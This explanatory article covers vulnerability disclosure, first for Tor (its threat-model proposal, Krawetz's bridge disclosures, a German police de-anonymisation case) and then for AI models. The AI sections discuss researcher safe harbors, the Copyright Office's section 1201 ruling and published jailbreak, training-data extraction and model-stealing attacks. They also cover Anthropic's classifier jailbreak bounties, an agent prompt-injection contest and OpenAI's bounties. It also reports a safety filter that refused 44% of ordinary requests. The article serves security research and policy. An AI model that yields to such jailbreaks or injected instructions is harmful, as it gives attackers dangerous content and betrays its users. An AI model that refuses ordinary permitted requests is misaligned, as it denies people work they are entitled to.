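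### A new threat model

Perry's document is Proposal 344 among Tor's numbered design proposals. He started it in July 2023, and it was still open in November 2026. The 2004 design had put traffic confirmation out of scope, on the assumption that an attacker at both ends would always succeed. Perry argues that this made all such attacks look alike, whether they worked instantly and invisibly or needed months of data and still produced false alarms.

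He sorted two decades of papers and real attacks into 19 kinds in three groups. The most severe are hidden signals inside Tor's protocol, such as tags, which let hostile relays recognize each other before the user has sent anything. The second group manipulates a client, for example by making it build more circuits or abandon its guard. The least severe attacks let an attacker see more traffic, for example by buying connection records from internet providers, and usually identify someone only in combination with another attack.

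Several of the 19 kinds remain open. For example, a censor who controls a user's internet connection can block every guard except the censor's own, and the client will quietly keep trying others from a list of up to 60 candidates. If the censor runs 1% of guard capacity, there is at least a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) that the list includes one of its guards. Perry lists the solution as neither implemented nor explicitly funded. Fourteen of the 19 kinds have no dedicated funding, although Tor has already fixed some of those.

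Perry also wants developers to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed before they decide on a response. In one of his examples, an attacker can knock out a fraction f of guard capacity and runs another fraction a that is unaffected. To expose a user, the attacker needs the user to have one of the vulnerable guards, to switch to a hostile one, and then to fall for a further attack that works with probability p. The chance of all three is

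f × a/(1 − f) × p

If f is 20%, a is 5% and p is 50%, the result is about 0.6%, which is much less alarming than the news that someone can shut down a fifth of Tor's guards. The method is useful now that AI tools produce many reports that assume the worst at every step. But p is often a guess, and developers under pressure have an incentive to guess low.

### A researcher who stopped waiting

In July 2020, Neal Krawetz, a computer forensics expert, published two weaknesses in Tor within about a week. He wrote on his blog that he did so because the Tor Project had repeatedly failed to deal with problems he had reported over several years, according to Cimpanu (2020) in ZDNet. The second weakness concerned bridges, which are unlisted relays for people whose government or internet provider blocks the public ones. Krawetz showed how to recognize obfs4, a common disguise for bridge traffic. TechNadu's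 *Researcher Discovered Two Zero-Days on Tor, but There Are More* concluded that a censor could use both weaknesses together to block every way of connecting to Tor. Krawetz promised at least three more disclosures, including one that would reveal the real addresses of Tor servers.

He called his findings zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers can exploit before the maintainer has had any time to fix them. The Tor Project denied that they were. According to Vumetric's *Infosec bod* (2020), a repost of an article in The Register, the project conceded that censors had found ways to detect bridge traffic, usually by inspecting it in transit. It did not answer ZDNet's request for comment.

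Tor had a fair case on the terminology, because these problems were not new to its developers if Krawetz had reported them years earlier. Krawetz did not break Tor's rules by publishing. None of the policy's examples of low to critical flaws involves a censor who recognizes Tor traffic. The nearest match is traffic fingerprinting, a research problem that the developers want to discuss in public. But Krawetz thought he had found a bug and could not get it fixed. He could only wait or publish, because the policy has no deadline for answering a report or fixing a flaw, and no one to whom a finder can appeal.

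The timing was also bad. The policy was still provisional and was due to take full effect on 1 August, two days after Krawetz's second post. In April, the Tor Project had laid off 37% of its team because donations fell during the pandemic. A process that relies on goodwill needs enough staff to keep people who report flaws informed, even when no fix is in sight. Krawetz did not return to private reporting. He later published criticism of Snowflake, another tool for evading censorship, according to *Tor 0 days & Bridges (Snowflake)*, a post on the Whonix operating system's forum.

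### A case without evidence

Krawetz published his methods, but details of other attacks came from journalists. In September 2024, German journalists reported that police had identified someone who used Ricochet, a discontinued chat program that ran an onion service on each user's computer. The attacks took place between 2019 and 2021. A reporter told DW that investigators had used timing analysis, which required extensive monitoring of parts of the Tor network.

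The journalists let the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, examine documents from the case. In *Is Tor still safe to use?*, isabela and pavel (2024) complained on the Tor Project's behalf that the journalists had given it only "a vague outline" and some broad questions. The two said they wanted the evidence they needed to find the weakness and warn users, not the journalists' sources. They asked anyone with information to email Tor's security team.

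Tor's developers could reconstruct most of the attack from the information they had. The police could find the guard of the user's onion service much as Øverlier and Syverson had in 2006, by connecting repeatedly until the service chose a middle relay the police controlled. An attacker with 1% of middle capacity has a 95% chance of this within 300 circuits (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Connection records from around the guard then gave a list of possible users, and the police could compare their connection times with the times when the service was online. For example, if a guard has 200 other users, each connected half the time, each independent check rules out about half of those who remain, and after eight checks fewer than one innocent user is left on average. The guard in this case had relatively few users, so the search went quickly.

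The developers could not work out how the police's relay detected that it was on the right circuit. It might have counted meaningless cells, spotted the distinctive pattern of an onion service connection, or looked for a burst of traffic that the police had sent, and these methods need different defenses.

The user probably had no protection against the earlier steps. Tor did not include a second layer of guards by default until version 0.4.7. An optional add-on existed before then, but the user's version of Ricochet lacked it. Ricochet-Refresh, the maintained successor to Ricochet, has had the second layer since June 2022.

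Tor's policy is written "by and for honest people of good intent", but its failure in the German case did not require anyone to have bad intentions. Police have reason to keep a working method secret, and journalists have to protect their sources. Neither had promised the Tor Project anything, and a $4,000 bounty was unlikely to change their minds. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, who saw the documents, told DW that he had found no evidence of danger to people who only use Tor Browser. That was useful to most users but did not help developers find the signal.

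The Tor Project wrote in an October 2024 update that the exact method was still unclear, and Perry's document repeated this two years later. The extra guards slow this kind of attack but don't prevent it. Perry expects the default version to protect an onion service for weeks, and the full version for several months, against an attacker with a perfectly reliable signal. Tor's developers don't know which signal the police used, so they cannot tell whether they have since removed it.

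## 2022 to 2024: researchers test deployed AI models without clear permission

Tor's developers had been inviting attacks for nearly two decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Outsiders started testing ChatGPT and its competitors at once, but most AI companies had not said what kinds of testing they would accept, so until 2024 researchers mostly had to guess. The companies had written their terms of service to stop abuse, and the same wording covered most safety research. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in those years, and several companies now pay for jailbreaks or publish rules for reporting flaws.

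### Rules written for abusers

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model, such as producing malware or hate speech, or getting around the safeguards. A researcher has to ask for the forbidden things to find out whether the safeguards work. The test therefore breaks the contract, even if the researcher deletes the answer and reports the problem the same day.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that they knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or why.

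They did describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors. Midjourney banned him after he showed that its image generator would produce close copies of existing works. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that people who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights might face legal action.

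A ban can also stop a researcher's unrelated work if that work needs the same account. Opening another account can be hard if the company blocks the person's email address and credit card too.

The legal risk was harder to judge. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues noted that security researchers had faced claims under the first law. For AI, they cited a lawsuit in which OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright claim, but they cited no case of an AI company suing a safety researcher.

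Many researchers went ahead anyway. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, according to Longpre and colleagues, and a good deal of published work tested its models. Others chose Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model they could test without an account. The paper's account of researchers' fears came from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out anyone the rules had deterred entirely, so the account may understate the problem. The account also came from people who wanted the rules changed.

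### Seven companies compared

Longpre and colleagues read the public policies of seven companies and scored each on the access it gave researchers, whether it paid for bug reports, whether it promised not to sue, and how openly it enforced its rules. These are some of the results, based on the criteria in their appendix.

| Company and model | Access beyond ordinary answers | Safe harbor | Appeal against enforcement |
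|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Scores for the five likeliest next words or word fragments | Security research and, from January 2024, some safety research | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | None | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | None | Security research only | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | None | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Downloadable parameters | Security research only | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | None | Yes |
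| Cohere, Command | None | Allowed stress testing but made no legal promise | No |

The paper's main text also credited Google with a safe harbor and Anthropic with a bug bounty, but its tables did not. Either way, the bounties and most of the legal promises covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. A company could pay someone for finding a way to read other customers' chats, but finding a way to make the model write hate speech broke the rules.

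Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this was the most important thing to change, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterwards that its promise did not apply.

Some companies let selected researchers test models before release or gave them special access. This helped the people they chose, but other applicants might wait months without an answer or never learn that they had been rejected. Researchers also strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances. Even with a fair selection process, the company would still have decided who could examine its models.

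### Two promises, and what researchers would owe in return

The paper proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized under the computer fraud law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbade the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The Tor Project makes a similar promise in its bug bounty terms.

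The promise would cover any behavior that the usage policy prohibited, including biased or dangerous answers. It could not protect anyone from criminal charges. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the reason, and only a government can make an exception for research.

The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, covered account bans. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake, and would offer a transparent appeal. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

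Researchers would have the same basic duties under both. They would test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting the service or harming other users, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they found someone else's private data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. These duties come from ordinary security research and work best when a flaw has one owner who can fix it. Longpre and colleagues did not explain how a researcher should handle a jailbreak that works on five companies' models.

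### Telling a researcher from an abuser

Companies had a serious argument for strict terms. Someone testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may send exactly the same request as someone who wants to make one, and the company sees only the text and the account, not the intention. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, abusers would make the same claim. A court applying a legal safe harbor can look at what the person did with the answer, but a filter has to block or allow the answer before it is sent.

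Longpre and colleagues accepted that this was the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor, and proposed two ways to handle it. In one, companies would let universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

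In the other, researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and schedules before starting. When an account set off an alarm, the company would check for a matching registration. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to researchers. Without registrations, it might have to investigate all 10,000 to find those 50. With them, it could look up the 50 and check whether their requests matched their plans. Anyone suspended despite registering could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

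Registration reduces the problem, but a student with a real university address can still have bad intentions. It also favors people with institutional backing. One suggested criterion was affiliation with a recognized research organization, which Southen, an artist, might have had trouble meeting. Under the proposal, companies would also have given up some control over who could criticize them, which they had little commercial reason to do.

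### The open letter and the companies' response

The researchers released the paper on 5 March 2024 with an open letter asking for both safe harbors. Two days later, DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The number eventually passed 350. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, some of the researchers argued that the existing rules put honest researchers at a disadvantage, since people with bad intentions would look for the same weaknesses anyway.

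In late January, before the letter appeared, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they were unsure what it covered. Anthropic later started a bounty for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects.

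These changes were narrow. In July 2023, several leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The researchers now wanted governments to require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them.

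### Three disclosures

Without common rules, researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, how long to wait, and whether to print the inputs that had worked. Some shared their results only with friends. Three well-known studies from 2023 and 2024 show how differently careful researchers handled disclosure.

Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023. They ran an automated search on open-weight models for strings of seemingly random text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse, then tried the strings on commercial models. When they tried several strings on each request, they succeeded on about 88% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 54% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% to Claude 2. They thought the strings might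 work so well on OpenAI's models because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Zou's group told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but did not state in the paper how long they had waited. They also released their code, arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones were already public, and that a determined team would have found it anyway. They were more careful with the models' output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) noted that they shortened the few examples in the main text and put four complete ones in an appendix with a warning.

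Wired reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the published strings but had no general defense. Anyone with the code could generate new strings. A longer delay might therefore have given the companies time to block particular strings, but it would probably not have removed the weakness. Tor's developers would probably have treated such a weakness as a research problem and discussed it in public, but they don't usually have to worry that an attack will produce instructions for a weapon.

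Milad Nasr and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, followed the usual practice in computer security more closely. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they found an odd request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and start reproducing text it had been trained on. To confirm that this was training data, they compared the output with about nine terabytes of text from the internet and counted only long passages that matched word for word. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal information, such as contact details.

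Nasr's group found the problem in July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also informed the developers of the other models in the study. In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that the request might violate its terms. The warning made the published request harder to use, but the model had still memorized the text, a distinction the group had stressed.

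This case also shows why a reporting deadline can matter more to users than to the company. The people whose contact details ChatGPT reproduced were not necessarily its customers, and they could not know they were affected until the researchers published.

In the third case, the researchers asked permission for the most sensitive step. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in March 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is about a company's secrets rather than harmful answers. A language model finishes its work on each word by turning an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for every word or word fragment it knows. It does this by multiplying h by a large table of parameters, W:

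scores = W × h

The model may score 100,000 word fragments, but all the scores depend on only d numbers. If d were 2, for example, every list of scores would lie on the same flat plane, however many scores it contained. Anyone who collects enough lists can therefore work out d, a rough guide to the model's size, and then recover W in a slightly scrambled form. Carlini's group spent less than $20 to recover this last layer of two small OpenAI models, whose values of d were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 would cost less than $2,000.

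The researchers told every company they knew to be vulnerable, and some that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked on them. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters, checked the results with the company, and deleted the data. They did not state in the paper how long the delay was. OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder before the paper appeared. This time they had something specific to change, because the attack relied on the detail the interfaces gave about the scores.

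By agreement with OpenAI, Carlini's group also left out the value of d for GPT-3.5. Three days later, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues published an independent estimate of about 4,096, so withholding the value protected very little.

None of the three groups reported retaliation, but they included well-known researchers at large institutions, who could expect OpenAI to answer them. A student or an artist might not have gotten an answer, and could not safely assume that a company would welcome the same experiment.

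### The copyright petition

Meanwhile, some researchers tried to remove the legal risk that section 1201 posed. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research, but it was unclear whether it applied to studies of bias or harmful answers.

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and several academics, including some of the people behind the open letter, supported him and asked for the exemption to cover all "trustworthiness" research. They argued that accounts, limits on the number of requests, and safeguards on answers could all count as digital locks, and that fear of section 1201 was discouraging useful work. The Justice Department's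 computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

The opponents included a trade group for app developers and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the exemption was too broad and might even apply to a disc player with AI features. They also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break. In the opponents' view, contracts with AI companies held researchers back, and the Copyright Office had no power to change those contracts.

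In October 2024, Register Shira Perlmutter largely agreed with this last argument and recommended against the exemption. She called the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright, but she found that the activities described were unlikely to violate section 1201 in the first place. She went through the three supposed locks:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a real lock, but researchers who open a new account after a ban are using a valid password. Most courts that had considered the question did not count this as breaking the lock, even if the user had no permission.
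- **Request limits.** Someone who waits before sending another request is complying with the limit, and the limit does not require a key or process to reach the copyrighted program.
- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak is still an ordinary input that the system processes like any other. An almost unlimited variety of other requests also gets through, so the safeguards do not control access to the program.

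Perlmutter also found little evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped anyone. Southen had finished his project despite the bans. Another group had cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but it had not mentioned section 1201. It had reported no trouble testing models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. An exemption would not have restored a suspended account, and might have implied that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

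The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, agreed about accounts and request limits but supported an exemption. It thought using a jailbreak to reveal a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a lock, and it gave more weight to researchers' statements that they were afraid. Perlmutter replied that none of them had named a project abandoned because of section 1201. That standard is hard to meet, since people rarely publish anything about research they decided not to do.

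She also had doubts about authorizing people to use a company's servers against its wishes. Every answer costs the company money to produce, and heavy unauthorized testing might make it harder to offer free or cheap services. This argument for strict terms would apply even if the company could recognize every researcher.

The Librarian accepted the recommendation in the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), calling section 1201 "ill-suited" to basic policy questions about new technology and urging Congress to consider them. The Hacking Policy Council was fairly pleased despite losing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explained that the council had repeatedly asked for confirmation that these research techniques did not violate section 1201, and had now received it.

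Calling the decision a "confirmation" is somewhat too strong, because Perlmutter was judging the activities described to her, and a court could disagree. The decision made a lawsuit under section 1201 look less likely to succeed. It did not change the computer fraud law, and a company could still close a researcher's account for breaking its terms.

Perlmutter invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next round, which is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the first comments from supporters of new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one that covers medical device repair, so the protection for ordinary security research is likely to continue until 2030.

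## 2023 to 2026: AI companies and contests pay for jailbreaks

Some researchers were still losing their accounts for testing models when others were invited to test them. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took turns attacking models from eight companies. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and earned points for tasks such as getting a model to state false facts or reveal a hidden credit card number. That was enough time to see that a model makes mistakes, but not to tell how much work a determined attacker would need.

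OpenAI already had a bug bounty by then, which paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security bugs, but it asked people to report jailbreaks and other safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted OpenAI's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The Tor Project excluded unsolved research problems from its own bounty on similar grounds. But even if a company can't remove a weakness, it may want to know how hard the weakness is to exploit, because that affects whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic began paying for this kind of information in 2024.

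### An invited bounty that nobody won

Anthropic wanted outsiders to attack its new classifiers, which check requests and answers, before it relied on them. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in the most dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times.

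The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first put each question to a model without safeguards and turned its replies into a checklist of details. Another model then scored the testers' answers against the checklist. An answer passed if it contained at least half as many of the listed details as the average reply from the unprotected model. Testers earned more for each extra question answered. They could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, feedback that a real attacker would not get.

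None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best tester got answers to six across all of their reports combined. Some testers had raised their scores by getting very long answers or by changing a question until it was nearly harmless, so these figures may overstate what testers extracted.

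One report seemed to succeed at first. A programming error had let through up to 128 more word fragments after the output filter flagged an answer as harmful. The researchers did not count the report as a success because the filter had worked. This was reasonable in a study of filters, but a customer would still have received the harmful text, and finding the error was a useful result of the bounty.

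The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, and Sharma and colleagues reported it in detail but left it out of the headline result. They argued that partial success is much less useful for a long project. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all of ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could look up some of the missing steps elsewhere or try a different jailbreak for each one, so the true chance of success is probably higher.

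The system that withstood the bounty program's attacks also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useless as a product. Anthropic still had to show that it could build a strong filter that customers would tolerate.

### A public challenge with four winners

By February 2025, Anthropic had reworked the classifiers so that they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary conversations. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how it then let anyone attack a protected model for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

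Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close but had to feed the model parts of one answer. It paid the four a total of $55,000, although it had promised only $30,000, and thanked them by name. It also described in general terms which kinds of attack had worked.

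Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total, and roughly 1% of them passed every level. Exactly 339 people also passed the first level, which suggests that Anthropic left out anyone who failed it and that the real share was lower.

Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated accounts that were repeatedly flagged. But a real attacker has more than a week and does not have to tell Anthropic what worked.

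The pay was modest for skilled work. Excluding small payments for completing surveys, the invited bounty paid about $92,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or just under $20 an hour. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour, and 335 of the 339 participants got nothing.

### What it means when everyone fails

Suppose n testers work independently and each has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

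(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For the 183 active testers in the invited bounty, the bound is 3/183, or 1.6%.

The result is therefore consistent with as many as one in 61 such testers being able to break the system. If a thousand people of the same ability tried, as many as 16 might succeed, and any of them could share the method with everyone else. In the public challenge, one of 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there is a 58% chance that everyone in a group of 183 would fail. The systems and questions differed, but the results alone give little reason to think the first system was stronger.

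The bound also assumes that testers are equally capable, yet a tester needed to make only 15 requests to be counted. If only 20 of the 183 had the skill and time for a serious attempt, the bound for people like them is about 14%. Testers who start from the same published jailbreaks also tend to fail in the same places, so 183 people may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Because Anthropic paid in full for half the usual detail, testers had no financial reason to look for anything better. A government or a terrorist group might keep working for months, for reasons other than $15,000.

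Later tests support this caution. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak against updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers of a system of this type on the same model made 695,000 requests and found 13 attacks that each got answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. Four of these got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. In the first bounty, the average active tester spent about 26 hours, so many may have stopped too early.

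Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. Testers found two serious attacks in 226,000 requests. The old rate would have produced about four, but even at that rate, two or fewer would turn up by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence for a cheaper two-stage version was somewhat better, with five serious attacks in 569,000 requests, compared with nearly eleven expected at the old rate.

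No bounty tester got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, an impressive improvement from 44%, and more than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. However, the bounty had produced the same kind of evidence for the two-stage version, and it was misleading.

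### A contest for attacks on agents

A contest held in March and April 2025 produced more than 62,000 successful attacks on AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a shopping account. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models for prizes totaling $171,800.

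The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of tools and a rule that participants had to make the agent break. In one, participants had to trick the agent into revealing another patient's medical records. The tools and records were simulated, much as on a Tor test network, so a successful theft exposed no real patient. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. An automatic judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts from the institute. Independent judges were important because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest, which ranked their own models.

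Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed an attack to the agent themselves, and in 27.1% when they hid it in material the agent would read. The second result is more worrying for the public because the victim of a hidden attack is the agent's own user. Participants also got every model to commit every type of violation at least once.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, including other companies' models.

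The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that all of them failed. OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had practiced for weeks, so it may have looked weaker than it was. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave people a reason to concentrate on easy targets. The prize pool came to less than $3 per success, so money was probably not the main motive for most participants.

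The organizers published shortened examples of attacks and planned to release test cases. They wanted to keep the leaderboard private and add new attacks from later contests, so that companies could not just train their models to resist known attacks.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI was more secretive about universal jailbreaks. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made the same offer for GPT-5 in September. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and considered applications from others, who had to submit their track record and a 150-word plan.

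OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five in April 2026 and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding app. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000, with GPT-5.6 as the main target.

Until then, only the first finder was entitled to the main prize, and anyone who came second could get only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. Paying only the first finder saves money but discourages people from continuing after a rumor that somebody has won. It also loses information, because two unrelated jailbreaks would reveal more about a model's weaknesses than one. OpenAI did not mention the first-finder limit when it raised the reward in July.

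The single-prompt rule makes success easy to verify, but it also makes the test harder than an attacker's actual task. Someone planning a biological attack could use a different prompt for each question, an approach that would have earned the smaller prize in 2025.

### Bugs cost more than jailbreaks

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a single report of a security vulnerability, but not a jailbreak, could earn up to $172,000. Pogorelec (2026) explained in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the ordinary maximum for a critical bug in a core product such as ChatGPT is $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, and bonuses for a well-written report and the researcher's past record can bring the total to $172,000. On 2 November, OpenAI mentioned improvements to the bounty in a post about hardening its systems. The top reward was $20,000 in 2023 and rose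 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

In March 2026, OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security bugs (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put its top reward at $7,500. OpenAI now runs three programs with very different rewards.

| OpenAI program | What it pays for | Highest reward | Who can enter |
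|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |
| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and some other kinds of abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 at launch | Anyone, through a public program |
| Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

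The difference in price is partly justified. A security bug can expose millions of customers' data, and engineers can usually fix it permanently. A jailbreak report may lead only to a better filter that the next tester gets around. But a universal jailbreak in biology could contribute to far more harm than a data leak, and $50,000 is not much for weeks of work by someone who knows both pathogens and language models.

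The safety bounty also leaves gaps. To earn a reward for hijacking a victim's agent, a tester must show that the attack works at least half the time. This keeps out flukes, but an attack that works one time in three is still dangerous, because it would hijack about 333 of every thousand agents that read a web page containing it. OpenAI has a better case for also excluding jailbreaks that produce only rude language or facts that a search engine would find.

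Google made a similar distinction when it opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for problems such as attacks that make a model take unwanted actions in someone's account. It did not pay for jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful answers through the products.

Anthropic also separates security bugs from jailbreaks. Its security bounty requires steps detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the bug. Anthropic also ran an unpaid reporting program until May 2026, when it closed the program to new reports and sent everyone to the bounty (Anthropic 2026). For jailbreaks that help with hacking, it opened a HackerOne program covering its Fable 5 model and proposed a scale for rating their severity. Anthropic wrote that no such scale was generally accepted, so companies and governments could not easily compare jailbreaks.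 Agreed ratings would help testers too. Tor's bug hunters could look up how much a medium-severity bug paid, while payment for a jailbreak is often at the company's discretion.

### What the finder may publish

Everyone who enters OpenAI's biology bounty has to sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the 2025 and April 2026 terms. OpenAI has good reason to keep the prompts and the model's answers secret, since a working universal jailbreak in biology is dangerous. Publishing such a prompt might never be safe, because a filter that blocks the exact wording may not stop a variation.

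But the word "findings" would, on its face, also prevent a tester from saying that GPT-5 failed on eight of the ten questions, or that OpenAI had left a reported weakness open for six months, though neither statement would help anyone make a weapon. The published terms give no date after which testers may speak, whereas a 90-day limit is common for software vulnerabilities. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, it did not say whether anybody had won the earlier prizes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, because somebody had, or because too few people were applying.

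The terms could also stop testers from warning other companies. In the agent contest, attacks often transferred between companies' models. A tester who breaks OpenAI's model and suspects that the same prompt works on Google's would apparently need OpenAI's permission to tell Google. In 2024, by contrast, Carlini's group told every company it knew to be vulnerable before publishing its attack on model parameters. OpenAI may well grant permission or pass on the warning itself, but it does not promise either in its published terms.

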